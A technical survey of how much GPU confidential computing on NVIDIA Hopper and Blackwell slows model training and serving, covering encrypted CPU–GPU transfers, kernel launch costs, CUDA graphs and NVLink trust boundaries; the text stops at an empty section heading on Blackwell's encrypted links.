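# Measured performance overhead of GPU confidential computing in multi-node training

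## What GPU confidential computing encrypts, and what counts as overhead

GPU confidential computing uses hardware protections to keep whoever operates a machine from reading or altering the programs and data on its graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in machine learning. A company could use it to train a model in a rented data center without trusting the staff with the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. NVIDIA released the first commercial version with its H100 GPU, in early access in 2023 and for general use in 2024.

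GPU confidential computing slows training, and published measurements of the slowdown vary widely. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured training steps that took as little as 11 percent longer on a server with eight GPUs. At the high end, *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) reports a step that took 41.6 times as long. Companies train their largest models on thousands of servers at once, but nobody appears to have published an end-to-end measurement of confidential training on more than one server.

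### The server and its attacker

A typical training server has one or two CPUs, which run the operating system and the training program, and eight GPUs. Each GPU has its own memory in the same package as its processor. PCIe, a general-purpose connection found in most computers, joins the CPU to the GPUs. NVLink, NVIDIA's much faster connection, joins the GPUs to one another, usually through switch chips called NVSwitches. A network card carries data to other servers.

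The CPU copies data to the GPU and sends it commands. The most common command is a kernel launch, which tells the GPU to run one function. A single training step can involve hundreds or thousands of launches, so the link between CPU and GPU carries a steady stream of small messages even when little data moves.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a security analysis of the H100, assumes an attacker with physical or remote access to the machine, who may control its boot firmware, operating system and hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines). The attacker can read the server's main memory, record or change traffic between CPU and GPU, load new firmware onto a GPU, or unplug it and hand it to someone else. The threat model excludes two kinds of attack that confidential computing (CC) does not defend against, which are an operator switching off the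 machine and laboratory attacks such as opening the GPU's package to probe the memory inside.

On the CPU side, the defense is a confidential virtual machine (VM), whose memory the CPU encrypts with a key that the hypervisor never holds. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. A confidential VM blocks access by attached devices as well as the operator, since an attacker might control a device too. This works for a disk or a network card, because the program can encrypt data before sending it. But a GPU has to compute on the data, so it needs the plaintext in its own memory, as Gu and colleagues point out.

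NVIDIA extends the trust boundary, which encloses the hardware assumed to be safe, to include the GPU. The GPU starts in a protected state that blocks outside access to most of its memory. It proves its identity and firmware version with a signed report, a process called attestation. It then agrees on secret keys with the driver inside the confidential VM. After that, the GPU and driver encrypt the data they exchange, which passes through a shared staging area in main memory called a bounce buffer.

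The cipher is AES-GCM. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how each message gets a fresh 96-bit value, which makes identical contents look different once encrypted, and a tag that reveals any change to the message. Sender and receiver each keep a count of messages, so a recorded message fails the check if an attacker sends it again. Encryption therefore adds a fixed overhead to each message and a further overhead for each byte. On an H100, Gu and colleagues could still read the unencrypted headers of the queue that carries commands to the GPU's control processor.

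GPU confidential computing leaves data inside the GPU package in plaintext, so the arithmetic units work on it as usual. Large training GPUs have their memory inside the package and so avoid the overhead of encrypting memory traffic. The RTX PRO 6000, a smaller NVIDIA GPU, has memory chips outside the package, and it encrypts traffic to them, according to NVIDIA's release notes (2025).

### Which links each configuration encrypts

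NVIDIA sells the protection in several forms, and the one that matters most for training is the treatment of traffic between GPUs.

| Configuration | GPUs in one confidential VM | CPU–GPU traffic (PCIe) | GPU–GPU traffic (NVLink) | NVSwitch chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 single-GPU mode | 1 | Encrypted | None | Not used |
| H100 and H200 Protected PCIe | 8 | Encrypted | Plaintext | Inside the trust boundary |
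| B200 and B300 eight-GPU mode | Up to 8 | Encrypted | Encrypted | Outside the trust boundary |

The H100 and H200 are NVIDIA Hopper GPUs, and the B200 and B300 are from the next generation, Blackwell. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* also lists single-GPU modes for the H200 and B200. In all three configurations, the CPU encrypts the confidential VM's main memory, and network cards cannot read or write GPU memory directly. Training across servers normally relies on that direct access.

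Protected PCIe, the eight-GPU configuration on Hopper, leaves NVLink unencrypted for speed, and a reply on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, confirms that a physical attacker could compromise data on those links. The eight-GPU configuration on Blackwell encrypts them. A lower overhead on Hopper would therefore be partly due to weaker security, and a comparison between the generations has to account for this.

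The evidence on Blackwell is also very recent. In August 2025, NVIDIA's release notes still limited each confidential VM to one Blackwell GPU. Verma and Drean published *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* in June 2026, and believed their measurements were the first public benchmarks of confidential computing on Blackwell. Asad and Grunseid's paper dates from the same month.

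NVIDIA says its newest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, puts 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs into one protected domain. On October 21, 2026, NVIDIA also introduced Confidential Bare Metal, which lets model developers run protected workloads on dedicated rented servers without virtual machines, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). The measurements by Verma and Drean and by Asad and Grunseid come from confidential VMs on Hopper and Blackwell and may not carry over to either product.

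### What a training step sends between GPUs

Training repeats one step up to millions of times. In the forward pass, the model makes predictions for a batch of examples. The backward pass computes how each weight should change to reduce the error, which takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. These corrections are called gradients, one number for each weight, and the step ends with a small update that applies them.

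Large models need many GPUs. The four main ways of dividing the work among them differ in what the GPUs must exchange and how often.

Data parallelism gives each GPU (or group of GPUs) a full copy of the model and a different share of the batch. To keep the copies identical, the GPUs sum their gradients once per step. For a model with 8 billion weights, at two bytes per gradient, each copy contributes 16 GB to that sum. Much of the summing can happen during the backward pass, because the gradients of the last layers are ready first.

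Tensor parallelism splits each layer's weight matrices across GPUs, and each GPU computes a partial result. The GPUs must add these results together before the next computation can start, so the sums are hard to overlap with other work. Each layer needs two sums in the forward pass, one after the attention block and one after the feed-forward block, and two more in the backward pass. A model with 80 layers therefore needs 320 sums for each portion of the batch it processes.

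Expert parallelism places parts of a mixture-of-experts model on different GPUs. Some layers in these models contain many subnetworks ("experts"), and each token (a word or part of a word) passes through only a few of them. Because the experts are on different GPUs, the GPUs must send tokens' intermediate results to the chosen experts at each such layer and then send the outputs back. Every GPU may need to send data to every other GPU in these exchanges, and the backward pass repeats both.

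Pipeline parallelism places successive layers on different GPUs. Each GPU sends its output to the next one, and gradients travel the other way in the backward pass. Only neighboring GPUs communicate, once in each direction for each portion of the batch, so this is usually the lightest traffic of the four.

Large training runs combine several kinds of parallelism. Engineers commonly keep tensor parallelism inside a server, where NVLink can carry its constant traffic, and use data or pipeline parallelism between servers, so a single job puts a different load on each encrypted link.

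The sums in data and tensor parallelism are both cases of all-reduce, an operation that adds up values from all GPUs and gives every GPU the total. A common method arranges the GPUs in a ring. With eight GPUs, each divides its data into eight chunks. In each of seven rounds, every GPU passes a chunk to its neighbor, which adds its own numbers, so that each GPU ends up with the finished total for one chunk. In seven more rounds, the GPUs pass the finished chunks around until each has all eight. Each GPU sends an eighth of the data fourteen times, or 1.75 times the size of its data in total. For N GPUs the factor is 2(N − 1)/N, which is always below 2. With the 16 GB of gradients above, each of eight GPUs would send 28 GB per step.

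NVSwitch chips can also do the additions themselves, which reduces traffic and leaves the GPUs free to compute. But a switch can only add numbers it can read, so this doesn't work on Blackwell when the links carry encrypted data.

### Slowdown and throughput loss

Studies of overhead compare the same job in two states, CC on and CC off, and report the difference in one of two ways. The slowdown is the time per step with CC on divided by the time per step with CC off. The throughput loss is the share of work per second that disappears. Either one gives the other:

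throughput loss = 1 − 1/slowdown

slowdown = 1/(1 − throughput loss)

Throughput loss and slowdown are nearly equal when the overhead is small, but they diverge as it grows, because throughput loss stays below 100 percent while slowdown has no upper limit.

| Source | Slowdown | Extra time per step | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid, training a 41-billion-weight model | 1.13× | 13% | 11.5% |
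| Verma and Drean, fine-tuning Gemma 4 31B on eight H200s | 1.48× | 48% | 32.3% |
| *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, worst case | 41.6× | 4,060% | 97.6% |

Verma and Drean reported their result as a throughput loss and the other two reported slowdowns, so "13 percent" and "32 percent" are not directly comparable. Asad and Grunseid use both measures in a single paper and call both a "tax". They give training overhead as ratios of step times, but most of the overhead of serving a model to users as drops in throughput. They report an overhead of about 50 percent for one unmodified serving program, vLLM, and 34 to 39 percent for another, SGLang. The vLLM figure measures extra time and is equivalent to a throughput loss of about 33 percent, slightly below the range for SGLang.

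For their "CC off" baselines, both teams switched off the GPU's protection and Intel TDX together but kept the job in a virtual machine. Their overheads therefore exclude any slowdown from the virtual machine itself, compared with running directly on the hardware. They also exclude attestation and the slower start of a confidential VM, which hardly matters for a training run of several weeks unless the machines restart often.

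The measured overhead also depends on whether the unprotected job can use features that CC disables. If it can, the overhead includes all the performance an owner loses by turning on CC. If both jobs run without those features, the overhead is lower because it includes only the slowdown from encryption.

### A model of the added time

Asad and Grunseid trace the overhead they measured to two independent causes: operations that each cost a fixed extra amount, and traffic that moves more slowly because the hardware encrypts it. Applied to a training step, that gives a simple formula:

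added time = (number of taxed operations × fixed cost each) + (exposed communication time × (link slowdown − 1))

Taxed operations are mainly kernel launches and other commands from the CPU. Setting up each exchange between GPUs also has a fixed overhead. Exposed communication is communication that does not overlap with computation, so the GPUs wait for it; the formula uses its duration with CC off. Link slowdown is the transfer time with CC on divided by the transfer time with CC off. A link that keeps 80 percent of its bandwidth has a slowdown of 1/0.8, or 1.25. If a job uses several kinds of link, the formula has a separate second term for each.

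In this example with invented numbers, a training step takes 1,000 milliseconds with CC off, including 200 milliseconds of exposed communication. CC adds 10 microseconds to each of 5,000 operations, for a total of 50 milliseconds. It also makes communication over the links take 1.25 times as long, which adds 200 × 0.25 = 50 milliseconds. The step now takes 1,100 milliseconds, a slowdown of 1.10× and a throughput loss of 9.1 percent.

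Suppose the same 200 milliseconds of communication uses a path that CC makes ten times slower. The second term becomes 200 × 9, or 1,800 milliseconds, and the whole step takes 2,850 milliseconds. The slowdown is 2.85×, although the GPUs compute as fast as before. A small job can slow down for a different reason. If a step has the same 5,000 operations but only 200 milliseconds of work and no exposed communication, the fixed costs alone lengthen it to 250 milliseconds, a slowdown of 1.25×.

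The formula can overestimate or underestimate the overhead. It counts every fixed delay in full, though some of these delays don't lengthen the step if the CPU issues commands well ahead of the GPU. It also tends to underestimate the effect of slow links. For example, if 100 milliseconds of communication runs alongside 150 milliseconds of computation, none of it is exposed, so the formula adds nothing. That is correct at a link slowdown of 1.1, because the communication takes 110 milliseconds and still fits. At a link slowdown of 5, it takes 500 milliseconds and runs 350 milliseconds past the end of the computation. The second term is exact only for communication that never overlapped with computation, as with most sums in tensor parallelism.

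### The case for cheap confidential training

NVIDIA advertises "near-native performance" for confidential workloads. For training, the reasoning behind such a claim can be set out in three premises:

1. Arithmetic inside the GPU runs as fast with CC on as with CC off.
2. A training step is mostly arithmetic, or hides its communication behind arithmetic.
3. Data can leave the server about as fast as before.

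If all of these hold, confidential training costs little.

The claim that confidential computing adds little overhead to the GPU's arithmetic has the best support. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) ran language models on the H100 and found minimal overhead in GPU computation, with most of the penalty in transfers over PCIe. Verma and Drean and Asad and Grunseid came to the same view on Blackwell. The design also gives reason to expect this, because data inside the GPU package is plaintext.

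Whether a step is mostly arithmetic depends on the job, because batch size, model size and the type of parallelism all affect how much computation there is per launch and per transfer. The second premise also depends on the third. Communication that fully overlaps with computation at normal speed may no longer do so once the link slows down, so a job can satisfy the second premise with CC off but not with CC on.

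The claim about data leaving the server has had the least testing. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports the best-known performance figure, up to 98 percent of unprotected performance. That figure comes from serving a trained model, Qwen 3.5, on B300 GPUs, where throughput fell by 1.0 to 7.5 percent depending on the load. It does not test the claim, because the workload involved no gradients and no traffic between servers.

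## The cost of moving data and commands between CPU and GPU

Confidential computing (CC) barely slows the GPU's arithmetic. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) timed multiplications of large matrices, the main operation in training, on one B300 GPU. The GPU performed 1,574 trillion operations per second with CC off and 1,570 trillion with CC on, about 0.2 percent fewer. They also packed 96,000 multiplications into a single command, so the CPU had nothing to do while the GPU worked. That job took 7.029 seconds with CC off and 7.038 seconds with CC on.

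Yin and Wang got a worse result for the GPU's own memory, which was 8.8 percent slower. Encryption can't explain the drop because the B300 does not encrypt this memory. They ran most of their B300 tests only once before they had to return the machine. Asad and Grunseid report no slowdown in memory access on the B200, though they give no separate figure for it. The test is worth repeating because memory speed limits some parts of a training step.

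CC can also slow arithmetic indirectly. Many programs time several versions of a GPU function at startup and keep the fastest. NVIDIA restricts precise GPU timers under CC because an attacker could use timings to infer secrets. Asad and Grunseid found that the usual timing function can return negative durations, so a program that relies on this function may pick a slow version. Programs can avoid this by reading a different clock on the GPU, a change NVIDIA describes in FlashInfer, a library of GPU functions.

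Apart from these two points, the evidence suggests that arithmetic runs at full speed. On a single GPU, the slowdown comes almost entirely from data and commands crossing PCIe.

### One transfer through the bounce buffer

Because the GPU can't read the confidential VM's private memory, a copy from CPU to GPU takes five steps, which Tan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *PipeLLM*, and Gu and colleagues describe for the H100:

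1. The training program asks CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on GPUs, to copy a block of data.
2. The CUDA library encrypts the block on a CPU core, using AES-GCM with a secret key and the current message count.
3. The library places the encrypted block in the bounce buffer, in memory that the machine's operator can read.
4. A copy engine, a unit on the GPU that moves data, fetches the block over PCIe.
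5. The copy engine checks the block's tag, decrypts the block and writes the plaintext to protected GPU memory.

Copies from GPU to CPU follow the same path in reverse, so the copy engine encrypts and a CPU core decrypts. Large transfers go through in pieces. When Asad and Grunseid traced the decryption calls during a copy of about 8 GiB from a B200, they counted 17,505 calls of about 517 KB each, a size that matches the bounce buffer.

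The sources disagree about which bounce buffer GPU traffic uses. Verma and Drean give the example of SWIOTLB, Linux's general bounce buffer for confidential VMs. Asad and Grunseid monitored SWIOTLB directly and saw it handle disk and network traffic but never GPU traffic, which used separate buffers managed by NVIDIA's driver. Their evidence is stronger, since Verma and Drean mention SWIOTLB only in passing. The difference matters mainly to engineers, who might otherwise tune the wrong buffer when trying to speed up GPU transfers.

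### The fixed cost and the cost per byte

Asad and Grunseid measured the speed of transfers of different sizes on one B200 with CC on. Dividing each size by its speed gives the time per transfer.

| Size of transfer | Speed | Time per transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 KB | 0.13 GB/s | 32 µs |
| 64 KB | 1.86 GB/s | 35 µs |
| 1 MB | 7.21 GB/s | 145 µs |
| 64 MB | 9.64 GB/s | 6,960 µs |

A 64 KB transfer carries 16 times as much data as a 4 KB transfer but takes almost the same time. A simple formula fits these results to within about 8 percent:

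transfer time ≈ 30 µs + 0.1 nanoseconds per byte

The second term corresponds to a speed of 10 GB/s and is the larger of the two above about 300 KB. Below that, the fixed 30 µs is larger, so sending a thousand small messages takes far longer than sending the same data in a single block.

Encryption accounts for little of the fixed overhead. Asad and Grunseid attribute 3 to 6 µs of a small transfer's time to encryption. The rest is other setup, some of which also happens with CC off. Yin and Wang measured a 32-byte copy from a Blackwell GPU to the CPU at 17 µs with CC off and 40 µs with CC on.

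For large transfers, all the teams found a steep fall in speed.

| Source | GPU | CC off | CC on | Speed kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | H100 | 55.3 GB/s | 5.8 GB/s | 11% |
| Yin and Wang | H200 | 55.3 GB/s | 10.0 GB/s | 18% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | 55.5 GB/s | 11.3 GB/s | 20% |
| Verma and Drean | B300 | 55.7 GB/s | 4–11 GB/s | 7–20% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | 51.6 GB/s | 3.5 GB/s | 7% |

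Asad and Grunseid's 3.5 GB/s conflicts with the roughly 10 GB/s they report elsewhere in the paper for the same path. The lower figure appears among results from a four-GPU test and the higher one comes from a single GPU, but they don't say whether this explains the gap. Most other measurements on recent GPUs support the higher figure.

Adding CPU threads doesn't speed up encrypted transfers to the GPU. In Asad and Grunseid's test, transfers ran at 10.2 GB/s with one or four threads and 5.4 GB/s with sixteen. They explain that each GPU's secure session runs on a single CPU core, and conclude that the only way to encrypt faster is to use more GPUs.

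Yin and Wang's results show that this conclusion is too strong, because the bottleneck is in each CUDA context (the set of resources a program holds on a GPU) and not in the GPU as a whole. Asad and Grunseid's threads all shared one context. When Yin and Wang opened several contexts on the same GPU, total speed on an RTX PRO 6000 rose from about 5 GB/s with one context to about 35 GB/s with 24. On the B300, several processes together reached 34 GB/s, 62 percent of the speed with CC off. Opening eight contexts took 5.2 seconds, so a program has to create them in advance and reuse them.

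Raw encryption speed isn't the main limit on transfers. When Yin and Wang disabled the CPU's encryption instructions, combined transfer speed in both directions fell from 40.4 to 5.5 GB/s, which confirms that the CPU does the encrypting. Disabling only the newest and widest of those instructions reduced that speed by just 3.4 percent, so a CPU with faster encryption would speed up transfers only slightly.

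### Pinned and pageable memory

Programmers usually speed up transfers by using pinned memory, which the GPU can read directly because the operating system does not move it. Ordinary memory is pageable, so the system may move it, and a transfer from it needs an extra copy. Verma and Drean found that pageable transfers are nevertheless faster than pinned ones under CC. On the B300, pinned transfers fell from 55.7 GB/s to between 4 and 11 GB/s, while pageable transfers fell only from 19.2 to 15.0 GB/s. Pinned transfers on Hopper kept a similar share of their speed, about 18 percent.

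Under confidential computing (CC), pinned memory loses its advantage because the GPU can no longer read it directly. This doesn't explain why pinned transfers become slower than pageable ones, and Verma and Drean guess that NVIDIA has not optimized the pinned path for CC. A training program that follows the usual advice to use pinned memory may show a higher overhead than necessary.

### One kernel launch through the command channel

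Commands need protection too, because an attacker who could alter them could make the GPU run different code. With confidential computing off, the CPU writes commands to a queue in main memory, and the GPU reads the queue directly.

Gu and colleagues traced part of how commands reach an H100 with CC on, in the driver that manages memory shared between CPU and GPU. This driver encrypts a list of commands and places it in a staging buffer. The GPU copies the list into its protected memory, decrypts it there and runs the commands, then writes back an encrypted signal so that the driver can track progress. The code that launches ordinary kernels is closed source, so they infer that it works in a similar way, with a security processor on the GPU checking and decrypting the details of each launch.

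Asad and Grunseid attribute the delay to the encrypted channel to the GPU's control processor. But according to Gu and colleagues, that processor communicates only with NVIDIA's kernel driver, while a separate CUDA driver handles most of the work of launching GPU kernels. It is therefore uncertain which component causes the delay.

On one B200, Asad and Grunseid found that confidential computing (CC) added about 12 µs per launch, raising the time from 3.45 µs to 15.7 µs. (They print the ratio as "3.5×", which matches the added time divided by the original time; the slowdown is 4.6×.) CC added almost no time to waiting for the GPU to finish. On a B300, Verma and Drean measured 7.4 µs with CC off and 26 µs with CC on, a slowdown of 3.5×, compared with about 2× on Hopper. They found that most of the added time went to setup before encryption began.

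Launches become slower still when a confidential VM has several Blackwell GPUs. Asad and Grunseid report about 31 µs per launch with eight GPUs, but do not make clear whether this is the total or the added time. Verma and Drean found that the overhead doubled from one GPU to two on Blackwell but not on Hopper, and could not explain why. Estimates from a single GPU will therefore be too low for a training server with eight.

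Whether slow launches lengthen a training step depends on how long each kernel runs, because the CPU can send the next launch while the GPU is still working on the current kernel. On Verma and Drean's B300, the average kernel must run for at least 7.4 µs to keep the GPU busy with CC off, and at least 26 µs with CC on. Multiplying the large matrices in a big model can take milliseconds, which is easily long enough for the CPU to send the next launch. Slow launches are more likely to delay small models, small batches and simple operations such as adding two lists of numbers.

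As an upper limit, suppose a step has 5,000 launches, each launch takes 31 µs longer, and none of the delay is hidden. This adds 155 ms, which would lengthen a 10-second step by 1.6 percent and a 200 ms step by 78 percent.

### The CUDA graph experiment

A CUDA graph avoids most of these launches. The program records a sequence of kernels once, and the CPU can then replay it with one command. Asad and Grunseid used CUDA graphs to separate the time spent on launches from the time spent on arithmetic.

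One test used a small program that imitates a language model producing one token for each of eight users. The program has 36 layers with five matrix multiplications each, plus one at the end, for about 181 launches per step. It ran on a B200, first with separate launches and then as a single graph.

| How the CPU launches the work | CC off | CC on | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 181 separate launches | 2,644 µs | 6,358 µs | 2.41× |
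| One CUDA graph | 2,500 µs | 2,589 µs | 1.04× |

With CC on, the graph took only 89 µs longer, and part of that went to sending the graph command and copying the result back to the CPU. The graph does the same arithmetic on the same GPU as the separate launches, so it would have slowed down about as much as they did if CC slowed the multiplications themselves. Arithmetic can therefore account for at most 3.6 percent of extra time in this experiment. Yin and Wang's test with 96,000 multiplications lowers the limit to about 0.1 percent, because it spreads the overhead of one command over far more work.

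The experiment also shows that 12 µs per launch underestimates the overhead for this program. CC added 3,714 µs to the version with separate launches, or about 20 µs for each of the 181 launches. Lost overlap between launches and GPU work can't account for all of this. Even if the GPU sat idle during every launch, 181 launches at 15.7 µs each and 2,500 µs of GPU work would take only about 5,340 µs, which is about 1,000 µs less than the measured time. Asad and Grunseid describe 12 µs as a minimum, and it is safest to treat it that way.

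For training, graphs help most when every step runs the same kernels on data of the same size. They are harder to use when the work changes between steps, as it can in a mixture-of-experts model, where the number of tokens sent to each expert varies.

### Copies that block the CPU

Programs normally hide the time a transfer takes by doing other work until it finishes. CC interferes with this because the CPU must encrypt the data before the copy command can return, and the thread that issued the command can do nothing else in the meantime. On an H100 with CC off, Tan and colleagues found that the command returned in about 1.4 µs for both 32 bytes and 32 MB. With CC on, it took 15 µs for 32 bytes and 5,252 µs for 32 MB.

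Confidential computing (CC) can slow a job badly even when the copies between GPU and CPU are tiny. SGLang normally prepares the next step while the result of the current one returns to the CPU. Under CC, the program has to stop and wait for that result, so the GPU runs out of work. This caused the losses of 34 to 39 percent that Asad and Grunseid measured with unmodified SGLang on one GPU. A model that could not use this overlap even with CC off lost only about 2 percent. Moving the copy to a separate thread lets the main thread continue. With this and related fixes, the loss on another model was usually close to zero and at worst 6.5 percent.

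The two teams that studied vLLM in detail disagree about why it slows down with CC on. Asad and Grunseid attribute the slowdown to the time CC adds to each launch. In their test on a B200, each step took 4.51 milliseconds with CC off and 6.79 with CC on. The extra 2.28 milliseconds is close to what 185 launches would add at 12 µs each, and vLLM still makes about that many per step because it records only parts of each step as graphs.

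Yin and Wang traced nearly all of a 26 percent throughput loss on a B300 to 1,138 small copies that each took 1,389 µs instead of 32 µs. When they then switched off vLLM's overlap between steps, throughput was 4,153 tokens per second with confidential computing off and 4,104 with it on, a gap of about 1 percent. The gap would have been about 8 percent if slower launches had added 2.28 ms to each of these steps, which lasted about 27 ms.

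Both explanations could be right for their own tests. Yin and Wang used a larger model and served 128 requests at once, so each step gave the GPU more work to hide the launch delay. Asad and Grunseid served eight requests with a smaller model, and their steps were too short to hide it. Large training jobs are more like Yin and Wang's test. Many also load the next batch of data while the GPU works on the current one, which depends on copies that don't block the main thread.

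Faster GPUs can show higher overheads because they finish their arithmetic sooner, while the delays at the CPU stay about the same. With the same software and model, Yin and Wang measured a loss of about 10 percent on an RTX PRO 6000 and 26 percent on the much faster B300.

### Single-GPU jobs with little overhead

The claim that confidential computing adds almost no overhead comes from studies of language models running on one GPU. In 2024, Zhu and colleagues tested three models on an H100, each handling one request at a time. Throughput fell by 6.9 percent for a model with 8 billion parameters and 4.6 percent for one with 14 billion, but did not fall measurably for one with 70 billion.

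The delay behind these percentages was nearly constant. CC added 0.56 milliseconds per token for the smallest model and 0.69 milliseconds for the middle one. The near-zero result for the largest model depended on the job being very slow. Each token took about 400 milliseconds, so a similar delay would have been less than 0.2 percent of the total, too little to detect. The delay was less consistent on an H200, where the largest model lost 2.3 percent, or 5.6 milliseconds per token.

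NVIDIA's figure of up to 98 percent can't come from a single GPU, because the model's 397 billion weights, at one byte each, don't fit in the 288 GB of memory on a B300. NVIDIA also used a version of SGLang with fixes for several of the problems above, including blocked copies and unreliable timers. Its figure is therefore what well-adapted software can achieve, and users with unmodified software should expect a larger loss. With unmodified vLLM on one B300, Verma and Drean measured a loss of 22 percent for short requests and 11 percent for long ones.

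Most of these measurements come from companies that sell confidential computing. NVIDIA makes the GPUs, Verma and Drean work for Tinfoil, Asad and Grunseid for Confidential.ai, and Yin and Wang for Phala, which also employed most of the team behind the 2024 study. All of them benefit if customers believe the overhead is low or easy to fix. They have also published unflattering results, and the tests mostly agree on the mechanism, so there is little reason to doubt the basic measurements. The greater risk is that they choose favorable models and settings for their headline figures.

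A team at Mozilla's Anonym, outside these companies, measured a moderate overhead on one H100 rented from Google Cloud. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports throughput gaps of 17.7 and 21.1 percent for two models at a fixed rate of requests. The paper divides each gap by the throughput with CC on, so the losses relative to throughput with CC off are 15.0 and 17.5 percent. The larger model lost more, which seems to contradict the 2024 study, but it is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion weights for each token. It therefore does less arithmetic per token than the smaller model, which has 7 billion weights. The team did not profile the GPU or the transfers, so the cause remains unconfirmed.

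### Jobs dominated by transfers

The overhead is much larger when a job repeatedly moves large amounts of data between CPU and GPU. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) measured one H100 serving three language models, which were swapped in and out of its memory. Throughput was 45 to 70 percent higher with CC off, so CC reduced it by 31 to 41 percent. Once loaded, a model processed requests at the same rate with CC on or off, so the whole difference came from loading.

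Slow loading matters less in training, which normally loads a model only at the start or after a failure. Software can also remove most of the delay. Yin and Wang cut the time to load a 120-billion-weight model onto a confidential B300 from 287 seconds to 8.4 seconds by preparing several CUDA contexts in advance. Both times are with CC on, so the 34-fold difference they report measures the software improvement, not the overhead of CC.

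Some jobs have to move model data constantly because the model doesn't fit in GPU memory. Tan and colleagues ran a model that needed 132 GB on an H100 with 80 GB, keeping the rest in main memory and loading it as needed. Throughput fell by up to 88.2 percent, a slowdown of 8.5×. This is close to the fall in transfer speed, as expected when the GPU spends most of its time waiting for data.

They also measured fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. They chose the largest batch that would run, so that the program had to move data in and out of GPU memory. Confidential computing reduced throughput by 14.0 percent for a model with 13 billion weights and 36.2 percent for one with 30 billion. The larger model lost more because less of it fit on the GPU. When models do fit, larger ones usually lose less, so comparing models by size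 without considering memory can mislead.

Tan and colleagues built PipeLLM, which reduces this overhead by predicting which data the GPU will need next and encrypting it early. Prediction is feasible because these programs usually go through a model's layers in a fixed order. Each encrypted message must carry the next number in a sequence, so a wrong guess that puts one message out of order can spoil all those encrypted after it. With PipeLLM, the throughput loss stayed below 19.6 percent across the models tested.

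Transfers can also matter when training on images, even if the model fits in GPU memory. According to Tan and colleagues, NVIDIA reported a significant overhead when training ResNet-50, an image classification model. In *Fastrack*, an early study of training and inference on one H100, Wang, Rajat and colleagues (2024) also chose models that need a lot of input data. These included ResNet; GraphSAGE, which learns from networks of connected items; and two-tower models, which recommend products or content.

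A rough calculation shows that the effect of slower copying depends on the type of data. A batch of 256 color images, each 224 pixels square and stored as four-byte numbers, takes up 154 MB. Copying it to the GPU takes about 3 milliseconds at 55 GB/s and 15 milliseconds at 10 GB/s. A small image model may finish its arithmetic in less time than that, leaving the GPU idle until the next batch arrives. For a language model, 4 million tokens stored as eight-byte numbers take up only 32 MB. Copying them takes about 3 milliseconds even with CC on, while a large model on a single server needs many seconds to process them.

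## The cost of traffic between GPUs in one server

When several GPUs train one model, they usually send far more data to one another than to the CPU. This traffic uses NVLink, which stays fast under confidential computing (CC). Yin and Wang copied data between two B300s in one confidential VM at 510 GB/s, about 45 times the speed they measured from CPU to GPU. They didn't report the speed of the same copy with CC off, so their result doesn't show how much CC slows the transfer.

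The overhead depends on whether NVLink and the NVSwitch chips lie inside the trust boundary, as they do on Hopper but not on Blackwell.

### Plaintext links on Hopper

On Hopper, NVIDIA put NVLink inside the trust boundary. Its documentation for Protected PCIe describes the alternative, in which the sending GPU's copy engine encrypts the data and the receiving GPU's copy engine decrypts it. Trusting the links avoids the latency this would add and the restrictions it would place on how programs can move data.

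In Protected PCIe, all eight GPUs and all four switches belong to one confidential VM, so no other customer's data passes through them. Attestation covers the configuration of the switches as well as the GPUs, according to NVIDIA's announcement of the mode. These measures are meant to protect against an operator who controls the server's software, but they don't protect the links from physical tapping.

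A tap on the links between GPUs would expose whatever they exchange, including gradients and the partial results of each layer. It could also expose the model's weights, because many training programs save memory by storing a different part of the weights on each GPU, and the GPUs send one another the missing parts as each layer runs. With eight GPUs, each one receives seven-eighths of the weights, so an attacker could copy most of the model from the links of a single GPU.

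The forum reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* lists three obstacles to such an attack. NVLink is proprietary, so equipment that can decode its signals is probably hard to get. The attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board to attach a probe. The probe might also disturb the signal enough to cause errors or a slowdown that the customer notices.

These obstacles make an attack harder but not impossible, and the reply presents the first as an assumption. PCIe is easier to tap because analyzers for it are common, as Nertney and Mandakolathur note. Their threat model includes "basic physical attacks", such as devices placed on PCIe or memory connections, and excludes "sophisticated" ones. They don't say which group an NVLink tap belongs to. Protected PCIe is reasonable against a dishonest administrator but weak against a government that can take a server apart.

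### Practical limits of Protected PCIe

Protected PCIe also limits a training team's choice of hardware and software. According to NVIDIA's release notes from August 2025, it works only on air-cooled servers with eight GPUs, and the only supported library for communication between GPUs is NVIDIA's own NCCL. The other libraries that some teams use to speed up expert parallelism are unsupported.

Training programs often run a separate process for each GPU. CUDA IPC normally lets one process open another's GPU memory, but Protected PCIe doesn't support it. CUDA IPC does work on Blackwell's eight-GPU configuration, where Asad and Grunseid used an all-reduce that relies on it.

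Direct copies between GPUs work only if the program first enables access between them, according to NVIDIA's operations guide (2025). Without that step, a copy would normally take a slower route through main memory, but under Protected PCIe it fails.

Protected PCIe can also interrupt long training runs, because it can't replace its encryption keys while a VM is running. Each message between CPU and GPU uses up one value from a limited supply, and when the supply runs out, transfers fail and the program crashes. The release notes recommend restarting the VM to get new keys, but don't estimate how often a training run would need a restart.

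A software bug can also make a benchmark overstate the hardware's overhead. NCCL 2.26.2 slowed some programs by up to 10 percent under Protected PCIe, and NVIDIA fixed the problem in the next version.

### Encrypted links on Blackwell

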